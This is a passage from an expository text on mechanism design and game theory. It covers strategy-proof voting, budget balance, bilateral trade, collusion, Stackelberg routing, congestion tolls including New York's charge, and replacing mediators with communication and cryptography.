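The proof relies on two facts about strategy-proof rules. First, if everyone's favourite is one of two sites, one of those two wins. Second, if a group gets its favourite site when everyone else ranks it last, that site wins whatever the others report, because any of them who could change the result would gain by doing so. Ninjbat shows that the group is then decisive over the other sites too.

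Suppose Anna ranks the mill first and the church last, while Ben and Carl rank the church first and the mill last. If the mill wins, Anna is a dictator. If the church wins, Ben and Carl are decisive as a pair.

Now split the pair. Ben switches to Anna's ranking of mill, ford, church, while Carl's is church, ford, mill. If the church wins, Carl is a dictator. If the mill wins, it keeps winning as the neighbours change their rankings one at a time:

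| Anna | Ben | Carl | Why the mill still wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| mill, ford, church | mill, church, ford | church, ford, mill | Otherwise Ben would report his old ranking |
| ford, mill, church | mill, church, ford | church, ford, mill | If the church won, Anna would report her old ranking. If the ford won, Ben would rank the church first, and he and Carl would get it |
| ford, mill, church | mill, church, ford | ford, church, mill | Otherwise Carl would have gained by reporting this ranking earlier |
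| ford, church, mill | mill, church, ford | ford, church, mill | Only the mill or the ford can win, and if the ford did, Anna would have reported this ranking earlier |

In the last row, Ben gets the mill although the others rank it last, so he is a dictator. The argument requires a third site, because with only two, voting honestly is a dominant strategy under majority rule.

A leader who picks her own favourite also gives nobody a reason to lie, but only because she ignores what the others want.

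### Payments that don't balance

Payments can make honesty each person's best strategy, but the money may have to leave the group. In the footbridge example, Anna's tax of 10 had to go to an outsider. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed in the 1970s that, in general, no efficient rule that makes truth-telling a dominant strategy can avoid this problem.

Suppose two neighbours are considering a project, and the net value to each, θ₁ and θ₂, may lie anywhere from −6 to 10. Because values vary continuously, the payments must have the VCG form. Each neighbour pays an amount *h* that depends only on the other's report, minus the other's value if the project goes ahead. The two payments add up to zero only if

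$$h_1(\theta_2)+h_2(\theta_1)=W(\theta_1,\theta_2),$$

where *W* is the total value of the efficient decision, or the larger of θ₁ + θ₂ and zero.

If both values are 10, *W* is 20, and if both are −6, *W* is 0, so these two cases add up to 20. If one value is 10 and the other is −6, *W* is 4, so the two cases of this kind add up to 8. But the left side has the same sum for both pairs of cases, *h*₁(10) + *h*₁(−6) + *h*₂(10) + *h*₂(−6). No choice of *h*₁ and *h*₂ can make that sum both 20 and 8.

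Laffont and Maskin (1980), in *A Differential Approach to Dominant Strategy Mechanisms*, derive a similar test for any number of agents and find an exception. Suppose *n* neighbours are choosing the width *K* of the bridge, and each values it at θᵢ*K* − *K*²/2. The best width is the average of the θs, and the total value is then

$$W=\frac{(\theta_1+\dots+\theta_n)^2}{2n}.$$

Each term in the expanded expression involves the types of at most two neighbours. If there are three or more neighbours, the designer can balance the budget by putting each term into the payment of someone whose type it doesn't involve. Laffont and Maskin conjecture that this is the only nontrivial case in which the budget can balance.

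The neighbours could also keep the money if everyone already knew what the bridge was worth to one of them. If that person were Carl, he wouldn't have to report anything, so he could receive Anna's tax without gaining a reason to lie.

### Trade between two people

The expected-externality mechanism balances the budget by requiring honesty to be best only on average, but it can leave people worse off than if they had stayed away. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no rules can make trade between one buyer and one seller efficient, voluntary and self-financing at once if the buyer's value and the seller's cost are private and independent, and can lie anywhere in two overlapping ranges. Trade is voluntary here if each trader, knowing their own value or cost, expects to do at least as well as by not trading.

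The continuous ranges matter. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller's cost is either 1 or 4, the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, and a fixed price of 2 allows every worthwhile trade.

To see where the conflict comes from, suppose the value *v* and the cost *c* are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Trade is worthwhile when the gap *g* = *v* − *c* is positive. The probability density of a gap of size *g* is 1 − *g*, so efficient trade gains an average of

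$$\int_0^1 g(1-g)\,dg=\frac16.$$

A buyer can pretend that his value is slightly lower than it is and get the same deal as a buyer with that lower value, even though the item is worth slightly more to him. To keep him honest, the rules must let his expected payoff rise with his value at a rate equal to his chance of trading. Letting a buyer with value *v* trade therefore raises the payoff of all buyers with higher values, who are a share 1 − *v* of buyers. Similarly, letting a seller with cost *c* trade raises the payoff of all sellers with lower costs, who are a share *c* of sellers.

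A trade with gap *g* therefore creates a gain of *g*, but it also requires the rules to leave the traders an average of (1 − *v*) + *c*, or 1 − *g*. The gains cover these payoffs only if the average gap among completed trades is at least one half.

When every worthwhile trade goes ahead, half of all possible pairs trade and the gain averaged over all pairs is 1/6, so the average gap between pairs that trade is only 1/3. The traders must then receive 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 in total, which is twice what trade creates, so somebody else has to supply the missing 1/6.

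### Several methods for the same trade

VCG achieves every worthwhile trade in this example. The buyer pays the seller's reported cost, and the seller receives the buyer's reported value. Each gets the whole gain *v* − *c*, and an outsider pays the difference between the two payments, which averages 1/6.

Without a subsidy, the best rule gives up the trades with the smallest gaps, because they add least to the total gain and most to the shortfall. If trade requires a gap of at least *d*, the average gap among completed trades is (1 + 2*d*)/3. This equals one half when *d* is 1/4, and the average gain is then

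$$\int_{1/4}^1 g(1-g)\,dg=\frac{9}{64},$$

or about 84% of the full gain.

A double auction can achieve this result if it sets the price halfway between the seller's asking price and the buyer's offer. In one equilibrium, a seller with cost *c* asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value *v* offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12. The offer reaches the asking price exactly when *v* is at least *c* + 1/4.

Now let the seller lead by committing to a take-it-or-leave-it price *p*. The buyer accepts with probability 1 − *p*, so she expects (*p* − *c*)(1 − *p*), which is highest at

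$$p=\frac{1+c}{2}.$$

She then earns (1 − *c*)²/4 on average and the buyer gains (1 − *c*)²/8. Averaged over all costs, these come to 1/12 and 1/24, for a total of 1/8, or 75% of the full gain.

A fixed price of 1/2 does equally well. The buyer and seller trade when the cost is below 1/2 and the value is above it. This happens a quarter of the time, and the average gap between value and cost is then 1/2.

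Myerson and Satterthwaite also study a broker who controls all trade and wants to maximise his own profit. He allows trade only when the gap is at least 1/2, which reduces the total gain to 1/12, and he keeps half of that.

| Method | When trade happens | Average gain | Share of full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG, with an average subsidy of 1/6 | *v* is above *c* | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best voluntary, self-financing rule | *v* is at least *c* + 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% |
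| Seller's best offer | *v* is at least (1 + *c*)/2 | 1/8 | 75% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | *c* is at most 1/2 and *v* at least 1/2 | 1/8 | 75% |
| Profit-seeking broker | *v* is at least *c* + 1/2 | 1/12 | 50% |

The percentages depend on how value and cost are distributed. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that when value and cost are independent, the best voluntary, self-financing rule always secures at least half of the full gain, and that no higher share can be guaranteed. Before this, theorists knew only that the guaranteed share was between 32% and 74%. Leadership does worse in the worst cases. If a coin toss decides which trader makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, results cited in the paper guarantee about 37% of the full gain, and in some cases the traders get less than 44%.

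The best rule, however, depends on the distributions and makes honesty optimal only on average. A designer who wants dominant strategies, exact balance and no losses for either trader is largely limited to a fixed price. Liu and colleagues credit this result to Hagerty and Rogerson, who proved it in 1987 for several broad classes of rules.

### When a leader can do better

A seller who commits to a price still doesn't know the buyer's value. Whatever she commits to, the result is an equilibrium of some game, and by the revelation principle a truthful direct mechanism can reproduce it. So as long as either trader can refuse to trade and no money comes from outside, the average gain can't exceed 9/64. The same limit applies if an outsider commits to terms for both traders.

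A leader who knows more can exceed this limit. If the seller knew the buyer's value, she could ask for just under that amount whenever it was above her cost. Every worthwhile trade would take place, and she would keep nearly all of the gain.

A government could also pay the VCG subsidy or force the traders to take part. If it forced them to use the expected-externality mechanism, trade would be efficient without a subsidy. If the mechanism split the expected gains equally, a buyer with value *v* would expect to gain *v*²/2 − 1/12, which is negative when *v* is below about 0.41. A seller would expect to lose if her cost were above about 0.59. But compulsion is unnecessary if the traders can sign a binding contract before the buyer learns his value and the seller learns her cost, because at that point each expects to gain 1/12.

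If the aim is instead to maximise the seller's profit, leadership is better. She earns 1/12, or about 0.083, by leading, compared with half of 9/64, or about 0.070, under the best rule for the group. However, the buyer loses more from her leadership than she gains.

Some changes in the setting help every method. Research cited in Garratt and Pycia's *Efficient Bilateral Trade* shows that trade becomes nearly efficient as the number of buyers and sellers grows. The paper itself shows that even two traders can reach efficiency if they are risk-averse enough, or if their wealth has a large enough effect on how much they value money. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem excludes these two cases by assuming that payoffs are linear in money.

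### Reaching the wrong equilibrium

The figure of 9/64 also assumes that the traders reach the right equilibrium. The double auction has many other equilibria, and the traders may instead settle on a customary price *p*. The seller names *p* if her cost is no higher and otherwise names 1. The buyer names *p* if his value is at least that high and otherwise names 0. Neither can gain by naming anything else. The average gain is *p*(1 − *p*)/2, which is 1/8 if *p* is 1/2, 0.045 if *p* is 0.1, and zero if *p* is 0 or 1.

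This procedure therefore only partially implements the best result. The seller's take-it-or-leave-it offer is more reliable, because the buyer has a single best response unless his value exactly equals the price. Her offer does better than the double auction when judged by its worst equilibrium, but no better than a fixed price of 1/2.

Leadership has a similar weakness when followers are indifferent or have to coordinate with one another. Theorists who assume that followers break ties in the leader's favour are judging her commitment by its best outcome. Novikov points out that this corresponds to partial implementation, while judging it by its worst outcome corresponds to requiring that every equilibrium be acceptable. A small bonus usually closes the gap between the best and worst outcomes when there is one follower, but it may not when there are several, because they can settle on a bad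 equilibrium even when none of them is indifferent.

A designer also can't always rely on careful participants to avoid bad equilibria. Csóka gives an example of the expected-externality mechanism in which three agents choose between no investment, a small one and a big one. Repeatedly eliminating dominated strategies removes every efficient pattern of reports. Two agents end up always claiming high values, and the mechanism chooses the big investment even when that investment loses the group 5. The example depends on ties between decisions. If every combination of types has a single best decision, honest reporting survives the elimination.

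### Agents who lie together

Ben could spare Anna her VCG tax by overstating his value, but collusion can also change the decision. Suppose the neighbours use VCG to decide whether to pave a path. After paying their shares of the cost, Ben and Carl would each gain 5, but Anna would lose 30. If everyone is honest, their values sum to −20, so they don't pave it.

If Ben alone claims that paving is worth 40 to him, the total becomes 15 and the path is paved. Without him the total would be −25, so he pays a tax of 25 for a gain of 5. But if Ben and Carl both claim 40, neither is pivotal, because removing either one's claim still leaves a total of 10. They get the path, pay no tax and gain 5 each, while Anna loses 30. They don't have to pay each other, and neither can do better by going back to the truth alone.

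Changing the VCG payments can't solve this problem in general. Laffont and Maskin prove that if decisions respond smoothly to every agent's report, no efficient rule that makes truth-telling a dominant strategy can withstand collusion by even one pair. To stop Ben from lying as a favour to Carl, the rules would have to keep small changes in Ben's report from affecting Carl's payoff. No payments can do this for both of them and still keep each honest individually. Laffont and Maskin also cite earlier work by Green and Laffont suggesting that small coalitions are unlikely to gain much per member in a large group. Such coalitions may not form if they are hard to organise.

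A designer can prevent collusion by giving up some efficiency. Hagen (2023) studies a buyer who wants several identical units from suppliers with private costs. If the suppliers can exchange money and units among themselves, the buyer has to offer a fixed price per unit to make honesty a dominant strategy and ensure that suppliers gain nothing by colluding.

Csóka, Liu and colleagues claim in *A collusion-proof dynamic mechanism* that their mechanism avoids collusion without losing efficiency or running a deficit. The mechanism, first proposed in 2024, generalizes the one in which agents report in order and compensate one another for changes in their expected payoffs. It also covers decisions made over time and actions that nobody else can see.

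In the project worth 10 or −6 to each of three agents, honesty guaranteed each an expected payoff of 3, out of at most 9 in total. In general, the guarantees $g_i$ add up to the highest total the group can expect:

$$g_1+\dots+g_n=W^*.$$

This means agents gain nothing by colluding against honest ones. It also makes every Nash equilibrium efficient. In equilibrium each agent must expect at least $g_i$, since otherwise it would switch to reporting truthfully, and the total can't exceed $W^*$, so every agent gets exactly its guarantee.

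This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems, because truth-telling isn't a dominant strategy and the guarantees apply only before agents learn their types. An agent who has learned that their type is unfavourable may expect to lose and want to leave. The designer also needs a prior, and the agents' private information must be independent. Csóka notes that the exact result no longer holds if independence fails even slightly.

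Csóka (2025), in *Prior-free Collusion-proof Dynamic Mechanisms*, removes the need for a prior by first asking each agent for the distribution of its own values, but the resulting guarantee is lower. In one example, three agents compete for an item. The first agent's value for it is between 2 and 14, the second's is between 5 and 11, and the third's is always 8. Each agent is guaranteed what it would expect if all three agents' values had the same distribution as its own.

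These guarantees are about 3.67, 3.17 and 2.67, or 9.5 in total. The maximum, from giving the item to whoever values it most, averages 9.94. Each agent can secure its guarantee by reporting honestly, so every equilibrium must give them a combined 9.5 or more, about 96% of the maximum. Csóka doesn't claim that the agents will report honestly.

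## What happens when both methods are applied to the same traffic?

Traffic allows a direct comparison, because an authority can pursue the same objective either by routing some of the cars or by charging tolls. The simplest example, named after Arthur Pigou, has two roads from a suburb to a city. The slow road always takes an hour. The fast road takes *x* hours when a share *x* of the drivers uses it.

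The fast road never takes longer than the slow one, so everybody takes it and everybody spends an hour travelling. If only a share *x* took it, the average time would be

$$x\cdot x+(1-x)\cdot 1,$$

which is lowest when *x* is one half. The average is then 3/4 of an hour. Drivers on the fast road would take half an hour, and those on the slow road would take an hour, as before. But no driver would choose the slow road for the others' sake.

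### Routing some of the cars

In Stackelberg routing, a leader fixes the routes of a share α of the traffic, and the remaining drivers then choose their own. The leader might be an internet provider that routes part of the data crossing its network. In *Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks* (2022), the leader's share consists of autonomous cars.

An authority that controls half the cars can send them all down the slow road. The others take the fast road, and the average travel time falls to 3/4 of an hour, the best possible. If the authority controls only 30% of the cars, the average is 0.3 + 0.7², or 0.79 hours.

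| Who controls cars | Cars sent down the slow road | Average for controlled cars | Average for the others | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | – | 1 | 1 |
| Authority with 30% | 30% of all cars | 1 | 0.7 | 0.79 |
| Authority with 50% | 50% of all cars | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Selfish fleet with 50% | 25% of all cars | 7/8 | 3/4 | 13/16 |

The authority's own drivers would gain by disobeying. When it controls half the cars, each of its drivers spends an hour on the slow road but could make the trip in half an hour on the fast one. The authority therefore has to bind them to their routes.

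In this network, the authority's effect comes entirely from controlling traffic, and moving first adds nothing. The other drivers take the fast road whatever the authority does, so the result would be the same if everyone chose at once.

The last row of the table shows a leader that cares only about its own cars, such as a delivery company. If it sends a share *s* of all traffic down the slow road, its cars spend a total of

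$$s+\Big(\tfrac12-s\Big)(1-s).$$

This is lowest when *s* is 1/4. The company diverts some of its cars to speed up the rest, but it diverts too few because it ignores the benefit to other drivers.

### When moving first makes traffic worse

Moving first matters when the follower's best route depends on where the leader's cars are. *The Price of Selfish Stackelberg Leadership in a Network Game* (Goldberg and Polpinit, 2007) studies two companies that each split their traffic between roads to minimise their own total delay. In the paper's example, the slow road takes 1.2 hours, and the companies have 60% and 40% of the cars.

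If the companies choose at the same time, each puts 40% of all traffic on the fast road, and the average delay across all traffic is 0.88 hours. If the larger company can commit first, it puts all its cars on the fast road, and the smaller one responds by moving a quarter of its cars to the slow road. The leader's total delay falls from 0.56 to 0.54, but the follower's rises from 0.32 to 0.39, so the average across all traffic rises to 0.93.

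Goldberg and Polpinit prove that when two companies share any number of parallel roads and delays rise linearly with traffic, selfish leadership increases total delay by at most 32.2% over simultaneous choice. The increase in their example is 5.7%, the largest they found for two such roads.

### What a public-spirited leader can guarantee

The computer scientist Tim Roughgarden asked how close a leader who controls only some of the cars can get to the lowest possible total delay. His strategy starts from the routing that achieves this minimum and fills the slowest roads first, because selfish drivers are least likely to use them. The leader gives each road the traffic it has in that routing until the cars it controls run out.

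When all the roads run in parallel between the same two places, the resulting total delay is at most 1/α times the optimum, however sharply delays rise with traffic. If delays rise in a straight line, it is at most

$$\frac{4}{3+\alpha}$$

times the optimum. Bonifaci, Harks and Schäfer (2010), in *Stackelberg Routing in Arbitrary Networks*, note that both bounds are tight, meaning that no lower number would hold in every case.

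Controlling some of the traffic can even be useless. Suppose the slow road takes 0.7 hours instead of an hour. Without a leader, 70% of drivers take the fast road and 30% the slow one, and every trip takes 0.7 hours. An authority that controls 30% of the cars can send them down the slow road, but then all the other drivers take the fast one and nothing changes. The best routing would average about 0.58 hours, so the ratio is about 1.21, exactly the limit that Roughgarden's formula gives for α = 0.3. The authority makes a difference only if it controls more than the 30% of cars that would have taken the slow road anyway.

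A little control helps much more when delay on the fast road rises sharply as it fills. Suppose the slow road takes an hour again and the fast road takes $x^{10}$ hours. With no leader, everyone still takes an hour. An authority that sends 10% of the cars to the slow road reduces the average to about 25 minutes, while the best routing would take about 17. That is about 1.5 times the optimum, far below the factor of ten that Roughgarden's general bound allows here.

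Swamy, in *The Effectiveness of Stackelberg Strategies and Tolls for Network Congestion Games*, gives a bound for parallel roads that takes account of how they clog. If selfish driving can cost at most ρ times the optimum on roads of a given kind, a leader with a share α of the traffic can bring this down to

$$\alpha+(1-\alpha)\rho.$$

For the road that clogs suddenly, ρ is about 3.5, so the guarantee with 10% control is about 3.3 instead of 10.

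These guarantees do not extend to networks in general. Bonifaci and colleagues constructed networks in which every strategy for the leader leaves the total delay far above the optimum, and the ratio between the two grows with the size of the network. This is true whatever share of the traffic the leader controls, short of all of it. In these networks, many groups of drivers travel between different places. In any group that the leader doesn't fully control, the selfish drivers choose routes that delay others whose road would otherwise be clear. These delays add up as the number of groups grows. A second version gives the same result when all drivers have the same start and destination.

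The construction needs delays that rise very steeply. If they rise in a straight line, selfish driving costs at most 4/3 of the optimum in any network, even with no leader. A simple strategy called SCALE then improves the guarantee to

$$\frac{(1+\sqrt{1-\alpha})^2}{2(1+\sqrt{1-\alpha})-1}.$$

Under SCALE, the leader sends a share α of each road's optimal traffic along that road. Controlling half the cars lowers the limit from 33% above the optimum to about 21%. Finding the leader's best strategy is NP-hard even for parallel roads with straight-line delays, but Bonifaci and colleagues show that SCALE comes within 12% of the best strategy in any network with such delays.

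### A toll on the fast road

A toll can reach the optimum on Pigou's roads without controlling any cars. When a share *x* of drivers uses a road that takes ℓ(*x*) hours, their total time is *x*ℓ(*x*). One more driver raises this total at the rate

$$\ell(x)+x\,\ell'(x).$$

The first term is the travel time the driver experiences, and the second is the delay the driver causes everyone else on the road. A marginal-cost toll charges each driver for that delay, calculated at the best routing. On the fast road, ℓ′ is 1 and the best *x* is one half, so the toll should be worth half an hour.

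Using the fast road then takes *x* + 1/2 hours, counting the toll as time. This equals the hour on the slow road only when *x* is one half. If more drivers used the fast road, some would gain by leaving it, and if fewer did, some would gain by joining it. Every equilibrium therefore has the best split, so the toll achieves full implementation. Like a VCG tax, the toll makes each driver pay for the harm to others, but drivers only choose between two roads with different prices and don't have to report anything.

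To set a toll in money, the authority has to know how traffic affects delays and what an hour is worth to drivers. If an hour is worth $20 to everyone, the right toll is $10. A $5 toll would leave 75% of drivers on the fast road and lower the average travel time to 13/16 of an hour, achieving three quarters of the possible gain. A $20 toll would empty the fast road and gain nothing. An authority that routes cars also has to know about delays, but it doesn't need to know the value of time. Swamy points out that it also needs no money or communication with the selfish drivers.

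The right toll also depends on who controls the cars. If two companies each own half the cars and choose routes at the same time, the best toll is worth only a quarter of an hour, because each company already takes into account the delay it causes its own cars. Swamy proves that tolls can produce the optimum for any number of such companies, even if their cars travel between different places and the companies value time differently.

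### When drivers value time differently

Suppose an hour is worth $30 to 30% of drivers and $10 to the other 70%. To get half the cars onto the fast road, the authority must attract some of the $10 drivers. Saving half an hour is worth $5 to them, so the toll has to be $5. A toll based on the average value of an hour ($16) would be $8. Only the $30 drivers would pay that, and the average travel time would be 0.79 hours instead of 0.75.

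*Pricing Network Edges for Heterogeneous Selfish Users* (Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden, 2003) examines this problem in general. Earlier methods of minimising total travel time required different tolls for different drivers on the same road, so the authority had to know each driver's type. Cole and colleagues prove that one toll per road is enough when all drivers have the same start and destination and all care at least a little about money. Their proof doesn't show how to find the tolls, but they also describe an efficient way to do so when there are finitely many types of driver and delays rise with traffic at a constant or increasing rate. Later researchers extended the result to drivers with different starts and destinations.

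Minimising total travel time does not always maximise the sum of payoffs. In the example, the $5 toll leaves drivers with time costs averaging $10.50 each. If only the first group used the fast road, this average would fall to $9.70, even though the average trip would take longer. A marginal-cost toll based on the money value of the delay produces this split. With 30% of drivers on the fast road, each additional driver costs the others 0.3 × $30 = $9, and a $9 toll keeps the second group away.

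*A Control Framework for Socially-Optimal Emerging Mobility Systems* (Malikopoulos, 2023) proposes that travellers report the value of their time and other preferences through an app, which then recommends a means of transport. The payments are meant to make it worthwhile for everyone to take part and report honestly, without running a deficit. But Malikopoulos doubts that auctions for road use would be easy to introduce, since traffic changes quickly and nobody knows how the public would respond.

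### Who gets the gain

If everyone values an hour at $20, the $10 toll alone doesn't make any driver better off. Drivers on the fast road spend half an hour and $10, and those on the slow road spend an hour, so each bears the same $20 cost as before. The toll raises an average of $5 per driver, which equals the value of the time saved, so whoever receives the revenue receives the whole gain. If the authority returns it in equal shares, everyone is $5 better off. The refund doesn't depend on which road a driver takes, so the toll still has the same effect on that choice.

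When drivers value time differently, some gain before any refund. With the $9 toll, the 30% who value time most each save 0.7 hours, worth $21, so they gain $12 after paying it. The others still take an hour and gain only when the authority returns the revenue, $2.70 per driver. On real roads they might be worse off until then, because the slow road would also become congested. *When Efficiency meets Equity in Congestion Pricing and Revenue Refunding Schemes* (2021) presents refunds that leave every driver better off, whatever their income or value of time. It also considers groups of drivers who take the refunds into account when choosing their routes.

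If the money can't be returned, the authority has to count the toll as a cost to drivers. *Pricing Networks with Selfish Routing* (Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden, 2003) shows that when delay is a linear function of traffic, such tolls can do no better than closing roads. But closing a road can help, as Braess's paradox shows. Suppose two routes lead to the city, each with one stretch that always takes an hour and another that takes *x* hours, where *x* is the fraction of drivers using it. Drivers split evenly and take an hour and a half. If an instant shortcut then lets drivers use both *x*-hour stretches and skip the hour-long ones, everyone takes it and the trip takes two hours. A toll on the shortcut worth more than half an hour restores the original split and saves everyone half an hour. Nobody pays the toll, so there is nothing to refund.

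### Charges in Stockholm and New York

Stockholm tried a congestion charge in 2006. *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2025) cites evaluations that found less congestion in the centre, as in London. Support among residents rose from 36% before the charge began to 66% a year later.

New York has charged vehicles to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street since January 5, 2025, except on two highways along its edges. Most cars pay $9 a day, or a quarter of that overnight. The latest official totals are in *ICYMI* (2026), a press release from the Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs the charge. In the first year, 27 million fewer vehicles entered the zone, a fall of 11%. Weekday traffic in the zone was 4% faster than in 2024, and buses were 2.3% faster. The MTA expected net revenue of over $550 million for the year,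 which helps pay for $15 billion of public transport projects.

The 11% figure compares actual entries with an estimate based on October 2023 counts, adjusted for the season. The MTA stopped updating this comparison after the first year, according to a 2026 webinar by the US Transportation Research Board. More recent figures therefore compare the charge's second year with its first. SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026) analyses the MTA's daily counts and finds that weekday entries from March to mid-September 2026 were 3.4% lower than in the same period of 2025.

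Measures of speed give conflicting results. SparkyData notes that the city's figure for yellow taxis has fallen to 6.5 miles per hour, the lowest in its open records. But comparing speeds before and after the charge doesn't show what speeds would have been without it. To estimate that, *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026) uses Google Maps data to compare New York with a weighted combination of other large US cities. It estimates that the charge made traffic in the zone 11% faster. The effect was 15% in the first four months and 10% after that, probably because some drivers returned after learning that the roads were clearer.

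Speeds also rose outside the zone, especially on roads leading to it. Cook and colleagues attribute the size of the effects to how sharply delays rise on busy roads, where removing a few cars saves a lot of time, as on the road that takes $x^{10}$ hours.

The main winners are drivers who never enter the zone. They save less time per trip than those who do, but they pay nothing and there are many more of them. Trips into the zone became 3.7% faster, which saves little more than a minute on a trip that averaged 36 minutes before the charge. That is worth far less than $9 to most people, although the MTA reports that some drivers save up to 15 minutes each way. In a revised version of their 2025 paper, Cook and colleagues estimate that drivers as a whole gain at least $14.3 million a week, before counting any benefit from the revenue.

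### How far these charges are from the best toll

A marginal-cost toll would depend on the delay each trip causes. New York's charge depends mainly on the type of vehicle, whether it is day or night, and whether the vehicle enters the zone. Ostrovsky and Yang (2025), in *Effective and Equitable Congestion Pricing*, calculate that a commuter who drives in and out currently pays $4.50 per trip, six times the $0.75 a taxi passenger pays. A delivery van that enters before 5 a.m. pays the overnight rate and can then drive around all day.

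Private cars make up only about a third of the traffic inside the zone, so Ostrovsky and Yang expected the charge to do little to reduce congestion there. The 11% rise in speed suggests that they were too pessimistic, but traffic has changed as one would expect from their argument. In 2026, weekday entries by cars, pickups and vans fell by 7% from the year before, while entries by taxis and other hired cars rose by 2%.

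Ostrovsky and Yang propose keeping the daily charge for private cars and charging taxis, hired cars and delivery vehicles by the trip or the mile, since operators already track those vehicles. They don't recommend an exact marginal-cost toll, because it would have to change with the street, the hour, the weather and the latest accident, and the city would have to track every car. State law also forbids charging passenger vehicles more than once a day for entering the zone.

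Even a crude toll depends on enforcement. New York records vehicles with cameras and bills drivers without an electronic tag at a higher rate. The charge has also needed political and legal support. The state suspended the plan in June 2024, before it began, and revived it that November at $9 instead of the $15 the MTA had approved. When the federal government tried to end the charge in 2025, a court order kept it in place while the case continued.

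## Who runs the rules when nobody is in charge?

New York's toll depends on cameras, a billing office and the courts. The footbridge collector does similar work on a smaller scale. He carries messages between the neighbours, works out the decision and the taxes, holds the money and makes sure people pay. The participants can take over each of these jobs, but this gives them new ways to cheat, and preventing that has drawbacks.

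### Replacing a mediator with conversation

In the game of Chicken, each player either yields or dares. The table gives a player's own payoff.

| Own choice | Other player yields | Other player dares |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 4 | 1 |
| Dare | 5 | 0 |

If the players toss a coin to decide who dares, each averages 3. A mediator can do better by choosing at random among three plans: both yield, only the first player dares, or only the second does. The mediator privately tells each player only their own move. A player who hears "dare" knows that the other will yield, and gets 5. A player who hears "yield" thinks the other is equally likely to yield or dare, so either move averages 2.5 and the player has no reason to disobey. Each player averages 10/3 under this scheme.

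Two players can't reproduce this just by talking. Both hear the whole conversation, so once it ends, neither player's move carries further information about the other's. Their moves must form a Nash equilibrium, and talking can only help them choose which one. Imre Bárány proved this and showed that four or more players can replace the mediator. Françoise Forges extended the idea to players with private information.

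Computer scientists do the same thing by splitting secrets into shares. Suppose the three neighbours want to know what the bridge is worth to them in total without revealing their separate values. Anna chooses a random slope, say 3, and uses the line 60 + 3*x*, which equals her value when *x* is 0. She keeps the line's height at *x* = 1 and privately gives Ben the height at 2 and Carl the height at 3. Ben and Carl share out the heights of 35 + 10*x* and 15 + 4*x* in the same way, so Anna holds all three heights at 1, Ben those at 2 and Carl those at 3. Each neighbour then announces the sum of their three numbers.

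| | Anna holds | Ben holds | Carl holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Anna's line | 63 | 66 | 69 |
| From Ben's line | 45 | 55 | 65 |
| From Carl's line | 19 | 23 | 27 |
| Sum announced | 127 | 144 | 161 |

The sums lie on the line 110 + 17*x*, so the total value is 110. Anna now knows that Ben and Carl together value the bridge at 50, but not how much each of them values it. Real schemes use remainders after division by a prime number, so that a single share reveals nothing about the secret. With more steps, a group can calculate other functions this way, including a mediator's random recommendations.

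If one neighbour announces a false sum, the three points no longer lie on a line. The neighbours then know that somebody lied, but not who. With a fourth neighbour, the three honest points would still lie on a line, so the neighbours could tell which point was false.

*Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) shows how many players are needed to replace a mediator when up to *k* of them may collude for gain and up to *t* others may do anything. Some of its methods need a punishment, a way for the other players to act that leaves the colluders worse off than if they had obeyed.

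| Number of players | What else they need | Smallest group if *k* = 1, *t* = 0 | Smallest group if *k* = 1, *t* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3*k* + 3*t* | Private channels | 4 | 7 |
| More than 2*k* + 3*t* | Private channels, known payoffs and a punishment | 3 | 6 |
| More than 2*k* + 2*t* | Cryptography | 3 | 5 |
| More than *k* + 2*t* | Cryptography, known payoffs and a punishment | 2 | 4 |

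The cryptographic methods leave a small chance of gaining by cheating, since a player might guess a key. In *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007) proved that smaller groups can't, in general, replace the mediator with only the help listed in the first two rows. They also showed that the group of four in the last row needs a directory of everyone's cryptographic keys, which the players have to trust instead of the mediator.

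Elchanan Ben-Porath had earlier proposed a method for three players that used a punishment and a conversation with a fixed number of rounds. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern proved that no such method can work for every three-player game. If everyone knows when the conversation will end, the threat of punishment stops working at some point before then.

The remedy is to make the end unpredictable. Suppose the players need everyone's share to learn a secret, which is worth 10 to each if all of them learn it, 40 to a player who learns it alone, and 0 if nobody does. In each round they exchange shares that are real with probability α and otherwise worthless, and nobody can tell which until all the shares are out. A player who withholds a share learns the secret alone with probability α, but otherwise the others stop and nobody learns it. Cheating therefore doesn't pay as long as

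$$40\,\alpha+0\,(1-\alpha)\ \le\ 10,$$

so α can be at most one quarter. The price is time, because the players then need at least four rounds on average. They also have to know roughly how much a cheat could gain.

### Two players and a cipher

Bárány's proof that two players need a mediator assumes they have unlimited computing power. *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* (Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, 2000) shows that two players don't need a mediator if their computing power is too limited to break a cipher.

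In Chicken, Anna shuffles the three plans, encrypts each player's move in each plan separately and sends Ben the result. Ben secretly picks one plan, scrambles the encryption of Anna's move again, which he can do without reading the move, and sends it back. Anna decrypts it and learns her move, but can't tell which plan it came from. She then reveals all of Ben's moves in their shuffled order, and he looks up the one in the position he picked. "Yield" appears twice in Ben's list, so if that is his move, he doesn't know whether Anna will yield or dare.

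Anna could cheat by encrypting a list in which she always dares. To prevent this, each player must prove to the other that they followed the instructions, using a zero-knowledge proof, which doesn't reveal the shuffle or the pick. If one player fails to prove this or stops early, the other chooses the move that most limits the cheat's payoff. In Chicken that move is to dare, which leaves the cheat with at most 1.

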